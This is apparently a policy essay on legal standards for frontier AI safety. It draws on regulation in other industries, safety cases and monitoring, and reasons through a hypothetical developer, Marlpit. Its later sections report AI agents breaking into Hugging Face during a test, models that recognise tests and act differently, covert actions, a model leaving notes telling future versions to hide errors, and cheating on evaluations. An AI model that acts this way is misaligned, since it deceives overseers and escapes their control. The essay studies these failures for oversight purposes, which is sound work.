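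Anthropic's record shows how quickly a detailed law could become outdated. The company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research, which it says has "proven difficult to operationalize". It also now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Some of these revisions loosened its obligations, so flexibility isn't always good for safety. But if a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, it would have locked in tests that their designers no longer trusted.

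Strict rules may also interrupt safety research. Researchers need to run capable models to find out how they misbehave, and OpenAI's summer restrictions covered some of that work. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment jobs into its new, more secure environments first. A law could give such research the same priority while still requiring containment. A complete exemption would be a mistake, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test.

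Spending on preventing misaligned action can also support other safety work. Better isolation and tighter permissions make it harder for a thief to steal a model's weights, and complete logs help investigators whether the culprit is a person or an AI agent. Misuse filters overlap less with these measures, so they are more likely to lose funding if Marlpit spends only the legal minimum on safety.

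Companies are already separating legal compliance from the rest of their safety work. Anthropic says that it will address legal requirements beyond its policy in other documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for emerging laws in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider practice (OpenAI, 2026). The separation lets engineers revise their methods without waiting for lawyers, but regulators could end up reading a document that engineers don't use. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does, however, include a risk tier for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't list among its three main areas of risk.

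## What mandatory safety rules achieved in other industries

Several of the duties proposed for AI developers already exist in other industries. American food processors and chemical plants have to write risk plans, and British offshore oil companies have to show that a platform is safe before they run it. American aviation officials let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of an aircraft. American companies that hold customers' data have to take reasonable measures to protect it, but they aren't given a list to follow. Accidents rise and fall for many reasons besides the law, so a fall after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule worked unless someone has compared it with what happened where the rule didn't apply.

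### Risk plans for factories and food plants

Management-based rules require a firm to write its own risk plan. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that a regulator can use a performance rule if it can measure the harm cheaply, and can prescribe equipment if firms are alike and their technology is stable. If neither is true, the firm knows much more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and the regulator may do better to require a plan.

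In one model, a firm pays a cost C to make a plan. It learns M, the amount it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, only by making the plan. Without a law, the firm makes the plan if it expects M to be larger than C, and then carries it out only if M is positive. What the law has to require depends on both conditions.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does following the plan turn out to pay? | What the law has to require |
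|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Following the plan |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to follow their plans. Even so, about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

Requiring firms to follow their plans, but not to make them, can backfire. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a saving worth $1 million. The expected payoff is $100,000, so a plan that costs $60,000 is worth making. Now add a 10% chance that the plan reveals a $2 million measure that benefits only the public, and that the law would force the firm to pay for. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. A law that merely enforced the safety frameworks AI developers already publish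 could likewise give Marlpit a reason to publish a thin framework or none.

Coglianese and Lazer think most problems need both requirements, and American food-safety rules have both. A processor must identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor them and correct any failures. Enforcement was poor at first. The agriculture department had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. A different agency inspected fish processors once a year, usually checking one product line, and about half the time that line wasn't running.

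Salmonella still became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the department had also set limits for salmonella and begun testing for it, so the improvement can't all be credited to planning. The figures for chemical plants are even harder to interpret. Damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal planning rule for chemical accidents came only in 1992.

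### What planning did to pollution

Pollution provides better evidence because only some states required planning. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those in the 14 states that adopted planning laws in the 1990s with the rest. Plants covered by the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reports that an earlier version of Bennear's work put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimated that federal and state pollution-prevention programmes, which it classes as voluntary, reduced annual releases by 11% to 15%.

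The comparison between states matters because a national trend, such as cheaper clean technology, would affect plants in states with and without the law. Massachusetts credited its law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also cut emissions by more than the national average without a similar law.

One weakness of Bennear's design is that states that choose to pass such laws may differ from the others in ways that also reduce pollution. Another is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported figures up or down, depending on whether regulators can check them.

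The gains from planning may shrink over time, because a plant will probably make the cheapest improvements first. But several participants at a Harvard conference, summarised by Coglianese and Nash, expected the largest effects to come later, when a company designs its next product or production process. Many also doubted that planning alone would make firms pay for major changes. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for planning to be the main form of environmental protection. A similar law might lead Marlpit to tighten its agents' permissions, which costs little, but probably wouldn't lead it to delay a model by two months.

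### Safety cases in the North Sea

In July 1988 fuel leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, a British oil platform, and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before and missed obvious faults. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The rules of the time were detailed and prescriptive. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp) says they encouraged companies to concentrate on compliance instead of assessing the risks of each workplace.

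Britain introduced safety cases for offshore installations in 1992, following Cullen's advice. In a safety case, the operator has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has made the risk "as low as is reasonably practicable", which means taking precautions until further ones would cost far more than they were worth. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) explains that Cullen wanted the regulator to accept the safety case before operations began. An operator with a poor safety case might therefore be unable to produce oil.

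Acheampong and colleagues studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions, between 1995 and 2011. After they adjusted for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the whole period. When they also adjusted for the price of oil, the estimated fall was only 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant. The data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 4% a year to a rise of about 3%. Oil prices rose during much of the period, so their effect is difficult to separate from the effect of time.

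The researchers credit the safety case rules with part of the improvement. But they had no figures from before 1992 and no similar platforms without safety cases for comparison, and they didn't know how much each operator spent on maintenance. At about the same time, Britain moved responsibility for safety from the energy department, which also oversaw production, to the Health and Safety Executive. According to Energy Voice, some people had seen the department's double role as a conflict of interest. Having a regulator with no stake in oil production may have mattered as much as the safety cases.

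### The safety case for the Nimrod

A safety case can also become a formality. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, described the accident in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) as a technical failure with deeper causes in how people had organised and managed the work.

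The Nimrod's safety case was finished 18 months before the fire. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review's findings in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, yet it missed the main dangers. Many of those involved treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway".

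Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the Ministry of Defence was writing about its own aircraft and, unlike the offshore companies, had no outside regulator to persuade. Marlpit could easily make the same mistake. If its agents had worked for two months without trouble, the staff who wrote the safety case would be tempted to assume from the start that the agents were safe.

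### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An American airline can't carry passengers in a new aircraft design until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. The FAA delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

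The FAA already had the power to refuse approval, but it lacked an accurate account of what it was approving. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about software of this kind and prohibited them from pressuring employees who act for the FAA. The FAA also resumed issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. These reforms did not solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it.

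Delegation doesn't always end this badly. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, and manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work throughout. Pilot training, air traffic control and decades of crash investigations also contributed to that record, so it doesn't show that delegation is safe. The clearest lesson for AI is that a product can change after a regulator has begun reviewing it. If Marlpit trained its agents further or gave them wider permissions, an approval based on the earlier version could be worthless unless Marlpit had to report the change.

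### Reasonable care of customers' data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed data security since the early 2000s under a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It expects companies to take reasonable precautions but, in most industries, doesn't specify them in advance. Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole hundreds of thousands of guests' payment details. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015 and let the case continue. A general duty could therefore cover new kinds of attack without Congress amending the law.

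Its vagueness caused more trouble when the FTC tried to order a company to improve. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a reasonable security programme without making clear what that meant. The FTC has since made its orders more specific. It also generally can't fine a company for first violating the general ban. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates that order. This approach would work poorly for AI agents if the first serious failure could also be the worst.

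It is hard to tell whether the FTC's approach has reduced the number of data breaches. The number that become public depends on how many hackers are at work and on state laws that require companies to notify victims. The duty of reasonable care also covers most American businesses, so there is no good comparison group. Companies can still try to hide breaches, as Uber did for about a year after a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people, even though the FTC was already investigating an earlier one. A duty of reasonable care therefore works better with a separate duty to report failures.

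### How far the comparison holds

Offshore regulators could study accidents without waiting for another disaster like Piper Alpha. They recorded 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, and researchers could calculate a leak rate because the regulators knew how many installations were operating. AI has no equivalent record. California's count of OpenAI's incidents, for example, doesn't include the number of runs. A law could require developers to report both incidents and runs, even before anyone agrees on which safeguards are adequate. The law's effect would still be hard to measure, because there are too few AI developers for a comparison like Bennear's, which covered 31,000 plants.

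Engineers in the older industries also understood their systems better. An oil company that must reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable can choose among valves, alarms and fire-resistant walls with known effects. Marlpit could apply the same standard to permission limits or a shutdown system, but it would struggle to apply it to training, because nobody knows how to make a model's goals reliable. The offshore approach is therefore better suited to measures that contain an agent than to measures meant to change what it tries to do.

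Testing a sample is less informative for AI than for food. An upcoming inspection doesn't change how much salmonella a chicken carries, but models now regularly distinguish tests from real use and could behave differently when tested. Regulators have experience with firms that behave better under observation. Coglianese and Lazer note that a factory may keep its surfaces clean only while an inspector is there, whereas an occasional visit is enough to confirm that it has installed refrigeration. Similarly, an AI regulator could check a developer's isolation and shutdown systems on occasional visits, but would need continuous records to learn how its agents behave.

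AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because a regulator would have few frontier developers to cover. The main American rule on chemical accidents at work covers more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Coglianese and Lazer find advance approval more attractive when the criteria for a good plan are unclear, when firms have reasons to hide what they find, and when the regulator has few sites to cover. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. But officials must also be able to judge the plans themselves, and to do so quickly. Officials at the agriculture department's two largest meat-inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review every plan, by which time a frontier developer's plan would be long out of date.

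## What standard could define adequate safeguards

Regulators need a standard for judging a developer's safety plan, and courts need one for deciding cases after an accident. Lawmakers could hold developers to their own published plans, common industry practice, reasonable care, or the state of the art. They could also set a numerical limit on risk, prescribe a list of measures, or require a safety case that a reviewer accepts.

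The same safeguards can pass one of these standards and fail another. Marlpit, for example, plans to have two thousand agents work on its research code for two months. The agents run in a sandbox with no route to the internet, and staff have shown in a drill that they can halt every copy within five minutes. An engineer reads the logs each morning, but nobody watches at night. Marlpit could buy monitoring software for $4 million a year that checks each action as it happens and alerts someone on call. Two of its five rivals use such software, and the other three read their logs once a day, as Marlpit does.

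| Standard | Who decides what is adequate | Evidence needed | Verdict on Marlpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own published plan | The developer | Records showing that it kept to the plan | Adequate, because the plan promises only a daily check |
| Common practice | Developers collectively | A survey of what rivals do | Adequate, because most rivals do the same |
| Reasonable care | A court or an official | The cost of a precaution, the size of the loss and the effect on its probability | Depends on a disputed probability |
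| State of the art | Technical experts | The best safeguards available | Inadequate without live monitoring |
| Ceiling on risk | A legislature or regulator | An estimate of the probability of disaster | Unknown |
| Prescribed measures | A legislature or regulator | An inspection | Inadequate until Marlpit changes how it stores its logs |
| Accepted safety case | The reviewer | An argument, with tests to support each step | Inadequate, because nobody watches at night |

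### Standards based on what developers already do

A rule that holds a developer to its own plan is easy to enforce, because a regulator would only have to confirm that the developer did what the plan says, such as having an engineer read the logs. The developer can hardly complain that the rule is impractical, since it wrote the plan. But a plan may promise little, and it may not cover the work that causes the harm. For example, OpenAI applies the risk processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, but to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

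A standard based on common practice keeps any single developer from deciding what is adequate. It protects Marlpit from a judge who expects precautions that nobody else takes, but it also excuses an industry that is careless as a whole. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) discuss a 1932 American case that raised this problem. Two tugboats had lost their barges and cargo in a storm. With working radios, the crews could have heard the weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios. The court held the two tugs' owners responsible anyway, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

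AI developers could easily all lag behind in the same way. Most of the safety frameworks that METR compared don't name misalignment or loss of control, so a standard drawn from them would require little protection against this danger. Because there are so few developers, common practice can also change abruptly. If one more of Marlpit's rivals bought live monitoring, most of them would have it, and Marlpit's safeguards would then count as inadequate, even though Marlpit had changed nothing.

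A state-of-the-art standard requires the best safeguards available, not just the typical ones. OpenAI's recent practice would probably set much of that standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which models use tools. Marlpit's morning check is far less extensive than OpenAI's monitoring.

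A standard that requires the best available safeguards rises whenever someone develops a better one, without new legislation. However, it takes no account of cost, so it could require a small firm to buy an expensive system that barely reduces its risk. The best available safeguards may also be inadequate, since a developer that used the best training methods in the world could still end up with a dangerous model.

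### The arithmetic of reasonable care

Reasonable care can take cost into account. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, turned its reasoning into a formula 15 years later. In its modern form, a precaution is required when it costs less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The loss includes any part borne by outsiders, so the test can require safeguards that Marlpit would not buy out of self-interest.

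Suppose that a disaster would cost $10 billion. If live monitoring lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by one in a thousand, it saves an expected $10 million a year. That is more than its $4 million cost, so Marlpit is careless without it. Marlpit doesn't have to buy the monitoring if the reduction is less than one in 2,500, where the expected savings equal the cost. A reduction of one in ten thousand, for example, would save an expected $1 million a year.

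A court could learn almost nothing from experience about which figure was right. Suppose the monitoring would eliminate the risk, so that the fall in probability equals each developer's yearly risk, and that five developers work without it for 20 years. They would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster if the yearly risk was one in a thousand, and a 99% chance if it was one in ten thousand. The size of the loss is just as disputable. Even at the lower probability, the monitoring would be required if a disaster would cost more than $40 billion.

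The test can also excuse a developer from adding a second safeguard. Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is one in a thousand with no safeguards, and that a sandbox and monitoring each cost $4 million and each stop 90% of disasters. The first one Marlpit buys saves $9 million a year. Only a tenth of the original risk then remains, so the second saves $900,000 and the test doesn't require it. But if the sandbox actually stops only half of disasters, adding monitoring saves $4.5 million, and the test does require it. A developer that overestimates its sandbox will therefore conclude that it needs nothing else. OpenAI now writes that the Hugging Face break-in showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

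Cost-benefit reasoning is much more dependable for cheap precautions. If Marlpit could cancel passwords that its agents don't need for $50,000, due care would require it even if it lowered the probability of harm by only one in 200,000. People would hardly need to agree on the exact figure. The tugboat radio was a cheap precaution, and so are many limits on permissions. Monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power is harder to judge.

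A court can reach a verdict without a calculation by asking a jury what a sensible company would have done. But a jury that knows a disaster happened may judge the risk to have been more obvious than it was, and the developer has to guess in advance what a jury would think. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a frontier developer's regulatory blueprint proposed liability for severe harm as a principle but lacked a workable standard, even though the force of its other obligations depended on one.

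### Ceilings on risk

A numerical ceiling avoids the argument about costs by setting a maximum acceptable risk. In an example from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system is unacceptably risky if it has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Other industries commonly set two limits. An activity whose risk is above the upper limit can't go ahead, and one below the lower limit needs no further precautions. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

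The objection to ceilings is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. To confirm the figure of one in ten million with 95% confidence by observation alone, a tester would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Engineers in older industries can measure how often valves and pumps fail and combine the results, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. One Marlpit engineer might put the yearly risk at one in 500 and another at one in 50 million, and neither could prove the other wrong.

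With estimates that far apart, the verdict depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Marlpit can't start work if it must prove that it is below the ceiling, but the regulator can't stop it if the regulator must prove that Marlpit is above the ceiling. A legislature that set the ceiling without assigning the burden of proof would therefore decide very little.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that it isn't enough for developers to list worrying scenarios and watch for warning signs. MIRI, a research institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, expects any such list to be incomplete, because a very unfamiliar system may do things nobody could have anticipated. It wants developers to estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. The criticism of lists is persuasive, but it also applies to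 MIRI's remedy, since an estimate of total risk has to include whatever nobody anticipated. The proposal makes more sense as a burden of proof on developers, who would have to stop if they couldn't defend their estimates.

Regulators could still set numerical standards for what can be tested. Marlpit might stage 300 break-ins to test its monitoring software. If the software caught all of them, Marlpit could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of break-ins of that kind. The result would not limit the total risk, because real agents might use methods that the testers didn't think of. It would still be far better evidence than an engineer's guess at the probability of catastrophe.

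Capability thresholds are another substitute for probabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared standards that include limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

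Even a perfect measure of capability would show only when a developer needs stronger safeguards, not which safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor the model, which becomes harder as models improve. These criteria are a sensible place to begin because testers can measure at least part of how well monitoring works.

### Lists of measures

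A list of required safeguards would let inspectors check for specific measures instead of relying on estimates. It could include many of OpenAI's changes since July, such as isolating untrusted code, training without live internet access and setting deadlines for responding to alerts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also mentions write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering the records of what agents did.

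If the law required write-once storage, Marlpit would fail an inspection because it keeps its logs in ordinary files. It could move them within a day and pass, but still have nobody on watch at night. The legislature could add live monitoring to the requirements, but only if someone had already thought of that safeguard.

According to Buhl and colleagues, specific rules are usually public and clear, regulators can enforce them consistently, and developers can often show compliance more cheaply. But such rules become outdated and give developers no reason to invent better safeguards, so they work much better for off-switches than for training methods.

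### How to build a safety case

Buhl and colleagues say a developer making a safety case must explain why its evidence is sufficient, which distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results or a checklist of good practices. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. A developer whose case relies on its own published framework must also justify the framework, for example by explaining why models below its thresholds are safe.

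A safety case has four parts, which for Marlpit might be the following.

- **Scope:** Two thousand copies of one version of the model will work on research code for two months without internet access. Marlpit must write a new case if it trains the model further or gives it wider permissions.
- **Objective:** The risk that the agents seriously harm anyone outside the company stays below a level that the regulator has set.
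- **Argument:** A series of smaller claims together imply that Marlpit has met the objective.
- **Evidence:** Tests, drills, records and expert judgements support each of those claims.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In a control argument, the developer claims that its precautions would stop the model from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that are credible.

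Marlpit's model is good at hacking, so the company can't argue inability and argues control instead. It claims that an agent is very unlikely to get out of the sandbox, that staff would notice an escape before it did serious harm, and that they could then halt every copy. Attacks by Marlpit's own testers support the claim about the sandbox, and the drill supports the claim about halting. But the engineer reads the logs only once a day, so an agent that escaped just after she finished would have almost 24 hours before anyone looked. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less time than that. A competent reviewer would reject Marlpit's case and could tell the company what to fix.

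The reviewer could find this gap without estimating the probability of a disaster, which is probably the best thing about safety cases. Under the other standards, the reviewer would either miss the gap or find it only because a rival or a legislator happened to think of live monitoring first.

Safety cases become much harder to write as models improve. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but had no well-established methods for making the other kinds. A trustworthiness argument is especially difficult because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers may therefore need evidence from inside the model, but they don't yet understand how models work internally well enough to provide it.

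Combining claims that could fail for different reasons can strengthen an argument that a model is trustworthy. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research is assessing four such claims inside OpenAI. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A model that avoided subversion only during tests might still be caught in ordinary work. But if models learned to hide their reasoning, several of the claims could fail together.

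Much of the published work on safety cases so far consists of outlines. AISI has planned sketches for models more advanced than today's, focusing on loss of control. Anthropic has published sketches too, and noted that a complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a safety case should ideally establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise how AI researchers have approached safety cases and apply methods from established safety engineering. Their case study concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals.

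There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, although Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows how a long document can give false assurance. Experts also disagree about how much assurance existing AI safety methods provide, so one reviewer might accept an argument that another would reject. Buhl and colleagues conclude that developers should start writing safety cases now, but that nobody should rely on them for decisions until the methods are more robust.

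### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

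The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the safety case, staff start a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

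The dissent is the most useful part for a company like Marlpit. An engineer who had to write the case against the deployment would very likely ask who watches the agents at night, and Marlpit would have to answer in writing. The vetoes protect less because everyone who holds one works for the developer and may want the run to succeed. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the leaders of a run directly responsible for its safety case and counting safety in their performance reviews.

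The September guidelines apply only to training, as The Indian Express points out, so they wouldn't cover Marlpit's two months of internal work. In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that it required a safety review before each new stage, including internal deployment. A law that copied only the September guidelines would leave out those measures.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement, but doubts that following all of them would give a developer a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about lists of precautions for much the same reason as MIRI. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a failed escape attempt is still evidence that the agent can't be trusted.

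His doubt fits the definition of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues use, which requires evidence of what staff have achieved. Much of OpenAI's proposal instead concerns what staff should do. Marlpit could appoint a dissenter, hold every meeting and store every log correctly, and still be unable to show that its agents were safe enough.

### Adequate compared with what

Standards based on common practice or the state of the art compare a developer with its rivals, but a ceiling on risk doesn't depend on what those rivals do. The comparison makes some sense for misuse, because if a competitor already sells a model that helps hackers, Marlpit may add little danger by selling a similar one. OpenAI's 2025 framework contained an exception for roughly that situation.

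That reasoning doesn't work for misaligned action. If Marlpit's agents broke into a hospital, the harm would add to any done by its rivals' agents, however careless those rivals were. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, similarly criticised OpenAI for treating training as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. He expected OpenAI instead to guarantee that it would not interfere with other businesses, and to treat any difficulty this caused in training as its own problem. Thezvi would tolerate some interference if the damage was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic.

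An absolute standard may be impossible for any developer to meet. Buhl and colleagues accept this for sufficiently advanced systems, which they think nobody should deploy until an adequate safety case is possible. A developer is more likely to accept it if its competitors face the same limit, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for wanting shared standards.

A standard could also compare AI with people. Developers of self-driving cars commonly use safety cases to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Marlpit could try to show that its agents break into other companies' systems no more often than its engineers do. But two thousand copies of one model, unlike two thousand engineers, might all have the same flaw and could all act on it during the same night, so Marlpit would have to compare the worst likely night as well as the average one.

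### Keeping a standard up to date

New models fail in ways that existing tests don't cover, so the tests have to change. OpenAI built new tests from the failures that led it to suspend its model for long tasks in July. A regulator could build tests from every developer's incidents, so that Marlpit's next model would have to pass a test based on a rival's accident. These tests would still cover only the kinds of failure that had already happened, which is a reason to require containment that doesn't depend on predicting how a model will misbehave.

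A safety case can have an expiry date. In the sample case Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and for some further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case. New evidence can also trigger an update, for example if a safeguard works less often in real use than in tests.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to learn which precautions work, then turn those into specific rules. The most advanced developers would have to write safety cases, while firms that reached the same level of capability later could follow the rules. This would help smaller companies, which may not be able to afford to produce a hundred-page argument. It would also give regulators time to learn before they wrote rigid rules, although the first few safety cases would cover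 the most dangerous models when reviewers had the least experience.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its engineers could revise a standard much faster than a legislature could, but they would be setting requirements for the companies that created the body. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the body tighten a standard immediately but requiring a regulator's consent to loosen it. For example, if live monitoring became the standard, Marlpit and its rivals couldn't agree among themselves to go back to reading the logs each morning.

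## Whether anyone can check that safeguards are adequate

A standard for safeguards protects people only if someone can tell whether a developer has met it. The available tests may be too weak to tell. Even with good tests, the people who run them may depend on the developer for access, money or permission to publish. Better tests will have to come mostly from research, but a legislature could do a lot to make testers more independent.

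### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

Suppose Marlpit wants to show that its agents attack outsiders in fewer than one task in 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no attacks in n independent test runs is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no attacks, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. To bring that bound down to one in 100,000, Marlpit needs about 300,000 runs without an attack.

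Even that result wouldn't be very reassuring. If Marlpit's two thousand agents each did one task a day and attacked outsiders once in every 100,000 tasks, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one attack in two months. To be 95% confident that this chance was below 5%, Marlpit would need about 7 million runs without an attack, which would take the same agents almost ten years at one task a day.

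The first 300,000 runs alone would take Marlpit 150 days. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Marlpit could test faster with shorter tasks or more machines, but strictly speaking it would have to start again whenever it trained the model further. A single attack would raise the bound to about one in 63,000, and Marlpit would need another 174,000 clean runs to bring it back down.

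The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agents' real work. Marlpit might reach 300,000 runs by repeating 300 scenarios a thousand times each. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, Marlpit has effectively run only 300 tests, and the bound is one in 100.

### Models that recognise a test

Test runs give a much weaker bound if a model behaves differently when tested. Suppose Marlpit's model detects 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only 3,000 of the 300,000 runs then provide information about its ordinary behaviour, so the bound is one in 1,000. At that rate, the agents would attack outsiders about 120 times in two months. If the model detects every test, clean runs provide no information about its ordinary behaviour, however many there are.

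In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for example by withholding or distorting information. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, though it is hard to say how much.

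One response is to read a model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test or is planning something else. This depends on monitorability, or how well a reviewer can detect misconduct from what a model writes and does. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Reasoning records that show no misconduct are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

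Another response is to examine records of real work, where there is no test for the system to recognise. Marlpit would probably learn more about rare failures this way than from another 100,000 staged runs, but it could find a failure only after it had happened. The method therefore suits minor misconduct that may precede something serious, such as the unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May, but not a failure whose first occurrence would be a disaster.

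### How much can depend on one scoring rule

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

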